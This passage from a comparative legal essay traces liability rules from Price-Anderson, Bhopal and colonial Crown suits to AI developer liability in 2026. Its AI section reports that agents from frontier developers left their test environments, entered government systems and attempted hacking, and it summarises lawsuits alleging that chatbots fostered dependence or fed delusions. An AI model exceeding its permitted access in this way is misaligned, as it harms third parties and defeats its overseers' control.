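The 1957 figures allow a rough estimate of the cap's value. If each reactor had one major release in 100,000 years, the most pessimistic odds given, and every release did the full $7 billion of damage, the damage above the $560 million cap would average about $64,000 per reactor per year. Insurers were planning to charge $130,000 a year to cover a plant in Massachusetts and $250,000 for Dresden, so the subsidy looks fairly modest. But the odds were guesses, and the estimate leaves out deaths and injuries.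 According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a mid-1960s update, which the AEC did not publish, projected even worse consequences because reactors had grown.

An average also understates the cap's value to General Electric, which was worried about a small chance of losing everything. The cap removed that chance, and a company would pay far more than the expected damage for such protection.

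Supporters have a strong case for the pool. Without it, the victims of a large accident might sue a single electricity company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid them $16 billion. But Congress could have required the pool and left the operator liable for everything above it, so this argument does not justify the cap. Supporters of the cap argue that companies would not have built reactors without one. The companies had good reason to exaggerate this, but General Electric had written the right to stop work into its contracts. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap, accepting that Congress had given victims a reasonable substitute for an ordinary lawsuit.

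### Bhopal: a settlement on the victims' behalf

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticide, at a factory in Bhopal, in central India. A cloud of toxic gas spread over crowded neighbourhoods nearby. The official death toll eventually reached 5,295, and campaigners believe the true number is several times higher. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half its shares, and institutions controlled by the Indian government owned about a fifth.

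American lawyers flew to Bhopal, signed up victims and sued Union Carbide in the United States. In March 1985 India's Parliament passed the Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act, which gave the government the exclusive right to represent every victim. Most victims were poor and could hardly have fought a multinational company alone. But the government was also a possible defendant, since it had allowed the factory to operate and public institutions held shares in the company that ran it. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in December 1989, ten months after the government had settled the case.

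The government first sued in New York, arguing that India's courts were not equipped for such a case. In 1986 Judge John Keenan disagreed and sent the case to India, on condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of Indian courts. The government then sued in Bhopal for more than $3 billion.

The Bhopal claim never went to trial. In February 1989 the Supreme Court, which was hearing appeals about an interim payment, announced that Union Carbide would pay $470 million to settle all civil claims and criminal charges. Nobody had consulted the victims. The judges later explained that they had assumed about 3,000 deaths and far fewer injuries than officials eventually accepted. Tribunals made awards on about 574,000 claims, so the settlement came to roughly $820 for each.

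Interest and the falling rupee increased the fund while people waited. Most of the injured received Rs 25,000 in the 1990s and the same amount again after 2004. In 1991 the Supreme Court revived the criminal charges and told the government to make up any shortfall in the fund. In 2023 the Court refused the government's request to make Union Carbide's successors pay more.

### Absolute liability

In December 1985, a year after Bhopal, a Delhi factory owned by the private company Shriram leaked oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid. M. C. Mehta, an environmental lawyer, already had a case in the Supreme Court about the factory's safety, and he asked the judges to consider compensation too. They decided *M. C. Mehta v Union of India* in December 1986, and law reports published the decision in 1987.

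Under the 1868 case *Rylands v Fletcher*, English law already made people strictly liable for harm caused when dangerous things they kept on their land escaped. But it allowed defences, such as that a stranger had caused the escape. Chief Justice Bhagwati, who had asked for "new tools" in the Bhagalpur blindings case, wrote that a nineteenth-century rule did not suit modern industry. Under his rule, a company that runs a hazardous business for profit must pay for any harm the business causes, however careful the company has been, and it cannot use any of the old defences. Indian lawyers call this absolute liability. Bhagwati added that larger and more prosperous companies should pay more, so that the award would deter them.

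The rule fitted the Bhopal case closely. Union Carbide said that a disgruntled worker had sabotaged the tank, which might have been a defence under the English rule but not under the new one. In 1988 a High Court judge relied partly on *Mehta* when he ordered the company to make an interim payment of Rs 2.5 billion, about $190 million. The company appealed, but the settlement then ended the dispute, so the victims of the disaster that had made the rule seem necessary never got a judgment under it. After *Mehta*, people injured by a chemical company no longer had to prove carelessness, though people with claims against the police still had to find a way around the state's immunity.

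In 1991 Parliament added a more modest scheme, the Public Liability Insurance Act, which made companies that handle hazardous substances buy insurance and pay fixed sums after an accident without proof of fault. The payment for a death was Rs 25,000, about $1,100 at the time. Victims could still sue for more. In 1996 the Supreme Court confirmed that *Mehta* was binding and held several chemical factories liable for polluting the groundwater around a village in Rajasthan.

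### The clause about nuclear suppliers

In May 2010 the Indian government introduced a nuclear liability bill, partly so that American companies would sell it reactors. Like the Price-Anderson Act, the bill put liability on the operator and capped the amount. All the operators were government-owned companies. After paying the victims, an operator could recover money from a supplier only if their contract allowed it or if the supplier had caused the accident deliberately or through gross negligence.

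On 7 June, more than 25 years after the gas leak, a court in Bhopal convicted seven Indian managers, sentenced them to two years in prison and released them on bail. The verdict caused an outcry while Parliament was considering a bill to protect foreign companies from the cost of an industrial disaster. Before passing the bill in August, members tripled the cap on the operator's liability to Rs 15 billion, then about $320 million. They also rewrote section 17(b) so that an operator could recover money from a supplier whose equipment had "patent or latent defects" without proving gross negligence. According to Mondaq's *India's Nuclear Sector Opens for Business*, a legal commentary that traces the clause to Bhopal, lawmakers wanted to stop suppliers from hiding behind corporate shells.

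The law was unusual, because other countries' nuclear laws generally shield suppliers, as the American one does. It still set a low limit on compensation for victims. The operator and the government together would pay at most about $450 million, slightly less than Union Carbide had paid in 1989.

Foreign suppliers disliked the clause, and India bought no American or French reactors under it, although high prices and Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 also contributed. In 2015 the Indian and American governments backed an insurance pool to reassure suppliers. *Back in Play*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the pool attracted little interest because companies still worried about its cost and their remaining liability.

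In December 2025 the government gave way and replaced the 2010 Act with a new law, usually called the SHANTI Act, which also ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation. The President assented to it on 20 December (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). According to CSIS, an operator can now recover from a supplier only where their contract expressly says so. *Modi's SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, an opinion article in The South First, points out that the governing BJP opposed weakening section 17(b) while in opposition in 2010.

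The new Act also links the cap to reactor size. Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* lists caps from Rs 1 billion (about $11 million) for the smallest reactors to Rs 30 billion (about $340 million) for the largest. Most medium-sized plants keep the 2010 cap of Rs 15 billion, now worth only about $170 million because the rupee has fallen. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains that the central government is responsible for compensation above the operator's cap. Even the highest Indian cap is about 2 percent of the American pool.

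### Who drafts, who is capped and who pays

The United States wrote its nuclear liability law before any disaster, when there were no victims to take part. Manufacturers, electricity companies and insurers could say what they needed, and refuse to build if they did not get it. The public had to rely on people such as Holifield, who lost, and Anderson, who got the safety reports published. After Bhopal, the victims did not write the rules either. The Indian government took over their claims, while judges and members of Parliament made rules that would apply to the next disaster.

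Congress capped the American nuclear companies' liability and in return could require that money up to the cap be available. India's judges set no cap on a chemical company's liability, but unlimited liability does little for victims who cannot get a judgment under it. The Bhopal settlement in practice capped liability at a figure based on a large underestimate of the number of victims.

The two cases also differ in who bears the costs. Taxpayers would once have paid most of the cost of an American nuclear accident. Now all reactor owners would share the cost up to the liability limit, which gives them a reason to care how safely their competitors operate. Victims would bear any cost above the limit. After Bhopal, one company made a single payment, and the victims bore most of the remaining cost.

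Timing cannot explain all of this. The United States had wealthier companies and faster courts, and Three Mile Island was a far smaller accident than Bhopal. India's nuclear law is a useful check because Parliament wrote it before any serious nuclear accident in India but with a chemical disaster in mind. Anger over Bhopal was strong enough to put the supplier clause into the law, but not to keep it there once the government wanted reactors that suppliers would not sell on those terms.

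## What the cases have in common and where they differ

American reactor makers got the liability law they wanted after three years, but people with ordinary injury claims against the Indian government are still waiting for theirs after 70 years. The table compares these two cases with eight others. Each lag starts with the first official proposal or, if there was none, with the event, law or ruling that raised the problem. If the rule has not changed, the lag is counted to 2026.

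| Case | Harm | Substitute remedy | Promoters | Opponents | Trigger | Lag | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Accidents involving Crown servants and premises | Suing an official whose damages the Crown paid | Lawyers, traders, unions | Service Departments | 1946 rulings against nominated defendants | 1921–1947: 26 years | Ordinary post; most injuries between servicemen |
| United States | Accidents involving federal employees | Private bills | Law professors, bar association, Roosevelt | Members of Congress content with private bills | Reorganisation of Congress | 1887–1946: 59 years | Policy choices, mail, deliberate wrongs, combat and others |
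| Texas City and Nevada fallout | Deaths from explosions; cancers | Special payment laws | Victims and their representatives | Government lawyers | None | 1953–2026: 73 years, no change | The exception for policy choices remains |
| Police raids, US | Drug agents raiding the wrong homes | Suing the agents | Senators | Justice Department backed a different bill | The Collinsville raids | 1973–1974: under a year | Earlier raids; most other officials |
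| British soldiers | Training accidents, faulty equipment | Pensions | Bereaved families, veterans, MPs | Ministers, until 1986 | Ministers' change of mind | 1947–1987: 40 years | Earlier injuries |
| American soldiers | Accidents and medical negligence | Veterans' benefits | Families, some judges | Supreme Court majorities | None | 1950–2026: 76 years, no general change | Bar remains, with narrow concessions |
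| India, ordinary claims | Road accidents, lost property | Suing the official; voluntary payments | Law Commission | Traders who disliked the exemptions; Railway Board | None; a 1964 ruling led only to bills | 1956–2026: 70 years, no statute | Seventeen in the 1967 bill |
| India, constitutional compensation | Deaths in custody, unlawful detention | Ordinary lawsuits | Petitioning lawyers, journalists, judges | State governments | Reports of the Bhagalpur blindings | 1980–1983: 3 years | Ordinary accidents; disputed facts |
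| American nuclear power | None yet | Private insurance | Reactor makers, electricity companies, insurers | A few legislators | Companies' threats not to build | 1954–1957: 3 years | Damage above $560 million |
| Indian chemical industry | Bhopal gas leak | Negligence claims | An environmental lawyer, judges | Chemical companies | Bhopal and a later leak in Delhi | 1984–1986: 2 years | In practice, the Bhopal victims |

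### How the starting date changes the lag

The longer lags depend heavily on where the count begins:

- Britain's Act of 1947 came 119 years after Brougham's motion in the Commons, 26 after the government appointed a committee, 20 after the committee's draft and one after the minefield ruling.
- The American Act of 1946 came 83 years after a House bill that would have covered torts, 59 after the House voted for Tucker's bill, 17 after both houses passed Underhill's and four after Roosevelt's message.
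- The repeal of section 10 in 1987 came 40 years after Parliament passed the section, 12 after an MP's failed attempt to change it, under four after officials began their review and five months after ministers announced their support.
- India has gone 70 years without a statute since the Law Commission's report, 62 since the gold case and 59 since the government introduced its second bill.

The choice of starting point can reverse a comparison. The United States took more than twice as long as Britain if we count from the first official proposal, but three years less if we count from the first complete scheme that the executive blocked.

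In all three successful cases, bills that had stalled for decades passed within four years of whatever revived them, so most of the delay was spent waiting for an occasion to act. In India, by contrast, the gold case led to two bills in three years, but neither passed.

Four of the lags in the table are three years or less, partly because they start from an event or a warning and so leave out any earlier years of neglect. These reforms were also smaller or easier to make. Judges made two of them without a legislature, the 1974 amendment covered one class of federal officer, and the nuclear law covered one industry.

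### Testing the explanations

Five explanations are worth testing against the ten cases: accumulated harm, the failure or cost of a substitute remedy, the state's growing contact with its citizens, lawyers with a draft bill ready, and a single disaster or court ruling.

The amount of harm does not explain how quickly the law changed. Bhopal, the deadliest disaster in the table, led to a new rule within two years, but the law stayed the same after Texas City. The Collinsville raids killed nobody, yet they led to a change in the law within a year. Congress passed the nuclear law before any accident at a commercial reactor had hurt the public.

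The gradual build-up of harm is also a poor explanation for the two general waivers. Britain kept its immunity for 113 years after the fire that destroyed Parliament, and Congress was probably receiving no more private claims in 1942 than in the 1840s. Road accidents in India and medical mistakes in American military hospitals have continued for decades without a general reform. Harm explains more where the public could see who had suffered, as with the families who campaigned against section 10 and the men whom police blinded at Bhagalpur.

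The failure of substitute remedies explains more of the cases in the table, including all three reforms that legislatures passed after long delays. British judges would no longer hear cases against nominated defendants, private bills took up too much of Congress's time, and British service pensions fell far behind court damages. This explanation also fits two of the cases in which nothing changed. The Indian government won the gold case, so the ruling caused it no difficulty, and Congress could pay the victims of Texas City and the Nevada tests by special law. The nuclear case fits too if insurance counts as the substitute, since insurers would cover only $60 million of a possible $7 billion in damage.

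American soldiers are an exception, because their benefits also fell behind damages but the bar on their claims remains. The difference seems to be who had to deal with the failure. In Britain the government's own lawyers had claims they could not bring to trial, and ministers had to defend in Parliament a pension scheme they had said was as good as damages. Members of Congress had to process private bills themselves. When American soldiers' benefits fall short, the soldiers and their families bear the loss, and they cannot change the rule. Indians with ordinary claims are in the same position. This suggests that a failing substitute for damages leads to reform when it causes trouble for people who can change the law.

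That does not account for the Collinsville raids, constitutional compensation or Bhopal. The remedies in those cases had been poor for years without concerning anyone in power, and public anger over particular injuries is a better explanation.

The growth of the state helps to explain why Britain and the United States had more claims to deal with after the First World War. It explains little about when reforms happened, because the growth was gradual and India's government expanded enormously without passing a statute. Growth can also work against reform. Making fertiliser for occupied countries and testing atomic bombs were new activities for the American government, and the size of the possible claims gave Congress a reason to leave the exception unchanged. Growth explains little about the soldiers' cases or the raids, and nothing about the two industries, where most of the defendants were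 private companies.

Lawyers had a complete bill in Britain by 1927, in the United States by 1929 and in India by 1967. Britain passed its reform 20 years later and the United States 17 years later, but India never did. Bills to limit the American soldiers' bar have also failed, so having a draft does not ensure reform. A ready draft was not essential either. Judges created the two Indian remedies without a bill, and British officials helped to draft the repeal of section 10 only after ministers had changed their minds. The nuclear bill came from a congressional committee and the industry's demands, and after Collinsville Congress passed something narrower than the Justice Department's bill. A familiar draft did make the last step easier in 1946, when Congress could add a tort bill that both houses already knew to a much larger law.

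Change came soon after a disaster, scandal or ruling in four of the ten cases: Britain in 1947, the raids, constitutional compensation and the Indian chemical industry. But the Texas City explosions, the gold case and the *Feres* ruling against American soldiers did not change the general rules. The other three reforms had no such trigger. A single event is therefore a poor predictor of reform unless somebody who can change the law already has a reason to do so.

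An explanation based on ten cases will fit most of them, so it needs to be tested on others. The Australian colonies and New Zealand can serve as a test because they inherited the same English rule and gave it up much earlier.

### Why the Australian colonies and New Zealand moved first

South Australia let people sue its government in 1853, seven years before Britain simplified the petition of right. Taylor's *John Baker's Act* traces the law to an unpaid building bill. In the early 1840s, the firm of Borrow & Goodiar built Adelaide's first permanent gaol for a colonial government that was running out of money. The firm claimed £32,022. In 1842, under pressure from its creditors, it gave up the claim for a final £6,432, which went to its bank. This brought the government's total payment to £19,800, and the firm became insolvent.

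One of its main creditors was an auction company whose chairman was John Baker. In 1851 the colony got its first partly elected legislature, and Baker, now a member, introduced a bill to let people sue the government. Several other members had money at stake in the same or similar disputes. The government had given the rest of the lobbyists bills of exchange that were dishonoured or land rights that it later declared expired. None of them had a claim in tort.

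The substitute remedy, the petition of right, was useless to all of them. The Act's preamble described it as slow, expensive and available only in England. The British government refused the first version of the bill, partly because it let judges decide whether a claim affected the royal prerogative. The second version gave that decision to the Governor and became law in November 1853. Under the Act, a claimant sued a nominal defendant. British judges rejected a similar device in 1946, but here a statute authorised it.

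The gaol claim came to trial in 1856. The jury awarded £35,405, about a sixth of the colony's annual revenue, although the judge had in effect told it to find for the government. The court ordered a new trial, and in 1857 Parliament settled the claim by voting to pay £10,000. The award alarmed people in the colony, but the Act stayed in force until 1972.

This is the clearest example of a remedy failing people who could change the law, since some of the unpaid creditors were legislators. Taylor adds that Baker was not acting only for himself. His first bill was broader than his own claim required, and insisting on that breadth delayed him by two years.

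New Zealand allowed lawsuits against its government because it needed outsiders to build the country. In 1871 the government was about to sign very large contracts for public works, and Thomas Gillies, a member of Parliament, argued that contractors needed an easy remedy against it. *The Problem with Suing Sovereigns* (McLay, 2010) describes how much the colony depended on foreign capital and on shippers who brought migrants. The Brogden brothers, English railway builders, would not rely on the 1871 Act and required a special statute for settling their disputes with the government.

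Immunity could also hurt the government that had it. In 1875 New Zealand stopped paying for migrants from continental Europe, and a Hamburg shipping agent called Sloman sued in London for his losses. His lawsuit failed because the English judges held that no legal person called the Government of New Zealand existed in England. New Zealand's own lawyers had been worrying about the same point. They wanted a refund of passage money for migrants who had died on the *Cospatrick*, a ship lost in 1874, and feared that a government that could not be sued in England could not sue there either. New Zealand recovered £2,562 by bringing the case in the name of the colony's agent in London.

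Public works explain why these governments accepted claims over contracts, but gave them less reason to accept claims over accidents, since an injured passer-by has none of a contractor's leverage. Until 1874, people hurt on South Australia's government railways had to petition Parliament for a payment as a favour. Parliament then made the railways liable for negligence, and in 1922 the courts extended the government's liability to torts in general.

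New South Wales lost its immunity by accident. It copied the South Australian law in 1857, and in 1876 it removed the government's power to block a claim by not naming a defendant. When government servants carelessly lit a fire that damaged somebody's property, the colony argued that the law covered only what a petition of right had covered. In 1887 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the colonies, ruled against the colony because the law covered "any just claim or demand whatever", according to the NSW Law Reform Commission. People in Britain could not sue their government in this way for another 60 years.

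Neighbouring Victoria had limited its 1858 law to contracts and kept its general immunity in tort until 1955. Both colonies' governments ran railways, so the growth of the state cannot explain the 68-year difference, which came from the few words limiting Victoria's law to contracts. Taylor tentatively suggests that Victoria's legislators added the limit to stop squatters from claiming the land they had occupied.

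New Zealand had started with the Victorian version. An 1874 editorial in The Evening Star pointed out that the government would soon be the colony's main transport company and asked where that would leave injured passengers. According to McLay, the limit to contracts ended in 1877. *The Search for Principle* (Geuther 2000) dates the first tort claims to an 1881 Act, which covered only damage from public works such as railways, roads and bridges.

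By 1909 the government's activities went beyond that list. A steam wagon delivering coal from a state depot hit a tram and badly injured the driver, who sued for £1,500. The judge held that a state coal mine was not a public work of the same kind as a railway or a bridge, so the driver had no claim. *Law and Justice* (1909), an editorial in the Dominion, contrasted him with a farmers' co-operative. The government had waived its immunity when the co-operative sued, which the editorial attributed to the number of votes the co-operative controlled.

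Within twenty months, New Zealand's *Crown Suits Amendment Act 1910* made the Crown liable for most torts. The Act does not mention the tram driver, so the link is only probable. If the two are linked, this supports the growth of the state as an explanation more directly than anything in Britain or the United States.

In all these places people could sue the government over contracts well before they could sue it over torts generally. The gap was 30 years in New South Wales, 39 in New Zealand, 69 in South Australia, 83 in the United States, 87 in Britain and 97 in Victoria, counting from the laws that opened or simplified contract claims.

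The exceptions were similar too. New Zealand's 1910 Act left out assault, false imprisonment, malicious prosecution and libel, as the American Act and the Indian bill largely did later. It did not count members of the Defence Forces as the Crown's servants, and it limited any claim for death or injury to £2,000. New South Wales listed no exceptions in its law, but its judges soon created one. In 1900 they refused to let a prisoner sue over an injury from a steam engine he had to operate in gaol, because they feared that such claims would put juries in charge of prisons. Judges elsewhere in Australia rejected that reasoning in 1957. In 1975 the NSW Law Reform Commission found that more than a century of broad liability had not disrupted the work of government.

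### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases from three countries are a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Baker said that New South Wales had copied his Act almost word for word. Jowitt cited the Australian laws when he presented the British bill, and the Indian judges in the gold case recommended the British Act to their own legislatures. New Zealand took its 1871 law from Victoria and later replaced its system with the *Crown Proceedings Act 1950*, a British-style law that also protected the Crown from claims by servicemen who could get a pension. Some of the similarities, especially in the exceptions, may come from copying.

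All the cases also come from places where somebody tried to change the rule, so they don't show how often harm leads to no proposal at all. Leaving out failures makes a large difference even within the table. The median lag is three years for the seven cases in which the rule changed, but 33 years when the three in which it has not changed are included, and those three lags are still growing.

The hardest problem is harm that nobody recorded. Taylor thinks South Australia has no early rulings on tort claims under the 1853 Act because nobody thought of suing. The index to the colony's parliamentary debates for 1874 lists four claims by five people over railway accidents, but we can't tell how many others never made a claim. Britain had only a count of the claims affected by the minefield ruling, about 122, and people living near the Nevada tests learned of their exposure years afterwards.

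This gap in the records most affects the accumulated-harm explanation. If unrecorded injuries were rising before the British and American reforms, harm may have contributed more to those reforms than the surviving evidence suggests. The Texas City and nuclear cases are firmer evidence against this explanation, because the deaths at Texas City were recorded and no commercial reactor accident had occurred that could have prompted Congress to act in 1957.

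## Frontier AI developers: what they can be sued for at the end of 2026

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer without anyone's permission, but winning is harder because courts have not settled how most of the existing law applies to AI. The Trump administration is nevertheless relying on that law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that those laws may not be strong enough.

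### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims. Someone suing a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her a kind of harm the law compensates. Carelessness is hard to prove because there is no settled standard of care for training or releasing an AI model.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, shows the difficulty of holding an AI developer liable for a chatbot's errors. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT made mistakes and had not believed the story. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and the judge refused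 to find that releasing a chatbot that sometimes makes errors is negligent in itself.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an AI model, the alternative might be a different training method or an extra safeguard, and the claimant would need experts to explain why it would have worked.

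She would also have to persuade the court that the model is a product, a word that traditionally meant a physical object. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. It held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts are products and suggested that software might be too. A chatbot is software, but like the encyclopedia it conveys ideas.

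### The chatbot lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the app had made her son emotionally dependent on it and lacked basic protections for children.

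The companies argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech covered what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She let most of the claims continue and ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, rather than about ideas it expressed. This was close to the distinction made in the mushroom case.

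Her ruling was preliminary and assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. The case therefore ended without a jury verdict or a ruling from a higher court, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow Conway.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release a new model sooner. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards, and that the company's terms did not allow people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

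Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides and three by people who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions or caused other psychological harm. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's belief that his mother was plotting against him. By the end of January 2026 OpenAI faced at least ten such suits, none of which had reached trial.

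All of these claimants have to prove causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which nobody else is liable, though they make exceptions. The Raines will have to show that their son would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently. The Adams estate will also have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen violence of this kind, because another person committed the murder.

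### Which company is responsible?

A hospital or an airline may build its own service on a developer's model, and its customers then decide what to ask it. Eastland reports that few precedents settle whether the developer, the business or the customer is liable when something goes wrong. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told her it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

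The clearest rulings so far concern companies that use chatbots to serve customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, but it did not have to consider whether the company that supplied the software was liable.

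### Evidence, contracts and money

The developer holds most of the evidence about a model's design, training and safety tests. American courts can order a company to disclose such documents, but usually only after the claimant has defeated the company's early attempt to have the case dismissed, and the company can argue that the documents contain trade secrets. Sometimes the claimant doesn't even have the conversation at issue. The Adams estate alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to hand over the son's full chat history.

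Contracts are another obstacle. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous year, and have sent most disputes to private arbitration. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits after serious injuries, particularly to children. The terms do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as Suzanne Adams. Courts are more likely to hold business customers to what they signed, and some contracts make those customers cover the developer's legal costs as well as their own.

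Even a claimant who wins might not collect everything, because a catastrophe could cost more than the company has. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims. The next month it reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. No American law requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe, as nuclear reactor owners must.

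### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In September the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. After Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers on 9 October to report incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm", according to Eastland. The task force did not say what would happen to developers that failed to do so.

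The victims of these incidents had not agreed to the developers' terms, and nobody can blame a customer for what an agent did in the developer's own test. These facts make their position better than that of most claimants, but three features of American law still stand in their way:

- Negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.
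- No settled rule extends vicarious liability to software, so the victim may have to show that the developer's staff were careless, for example in how they built or watched the test environment.
- The main federal hacking law lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it requires intentional access to a computer. The developer can reply that none of its staff intended the agent to go there.

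Members of Congress soon responded to the incidents with bills. In July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This would help to stop an agent but would not compensate its victims. At a Senate hearing in the autumn, members of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

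### Proposals to extend liability

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of the federal bills on AI liability. The most detailed is the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025. According to its sponsors' summary, the bill would settle whether AI is a product by creating a product liability law for it (Durbin and Hawley, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). People could sue a developer in federal court over a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the system or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue too.

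Several of the bill's clauses address the practical obstacles. It would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, in contracts with businesses as well as consumers. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could claim from the company that had deployed the system, which could then try to recover the money from the developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint somebody in the United States to receive lawsuits. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The law would also apply to injuries that happened before it passed if the lawsuit began afterwards.

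Claimants would still have to prove a defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the bill borrows from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. It also notes that one route to a claim depends on showing a reasonable alternative design. That would be expensive for a family without access to the company's research.

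Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft on 7 October 2026. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It is aimed at cases like the hacking incidents, where the victims were not customers.

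The SAFE AI Act also focuses on third parties. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford judge it the strongest of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The other two are Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

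Under the SAFE AI Act, an organisation that an escaped agent had hacked would have a claim, but the parents of a ChatGPT user might not, since their child was the customer rather than a third party. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Its sponsors' announcement of the outline gave more attention to civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The government collects these fines, so they may deter a company but do not compensate anybody.

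### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published two model bills for state legislatures. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. The other bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of that second bill, compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which it describes as dangerous even when people take precautions.

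The second bill would apply if a model caused any of the following, in one event or over twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

Only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm would count. Companies that only used a model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to shift liability to them. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. If it published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, it would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Victims could sue as a group within six years of discovering their injuries, and developers could not force them into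 arbitration.

Victims would still have to show that the model had caused the harm, but not that anybody had been careless or that the model was defective. That would remove most of the dispute over evidence. But the thresholds are high. If a model caused 99 deaths and no other large-scale harm, the families would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability, and so would the families now suing OpenAI. The summary also includes no requirement to hold insurance. Strict liability makes a judgment easier to get, but it does not ensure that the company can pay, which matters more the larger the catastrophe.

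### Safe harbours and pre-emption

Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a safe harbour, which would shield them from liability if they were transparent about their models.

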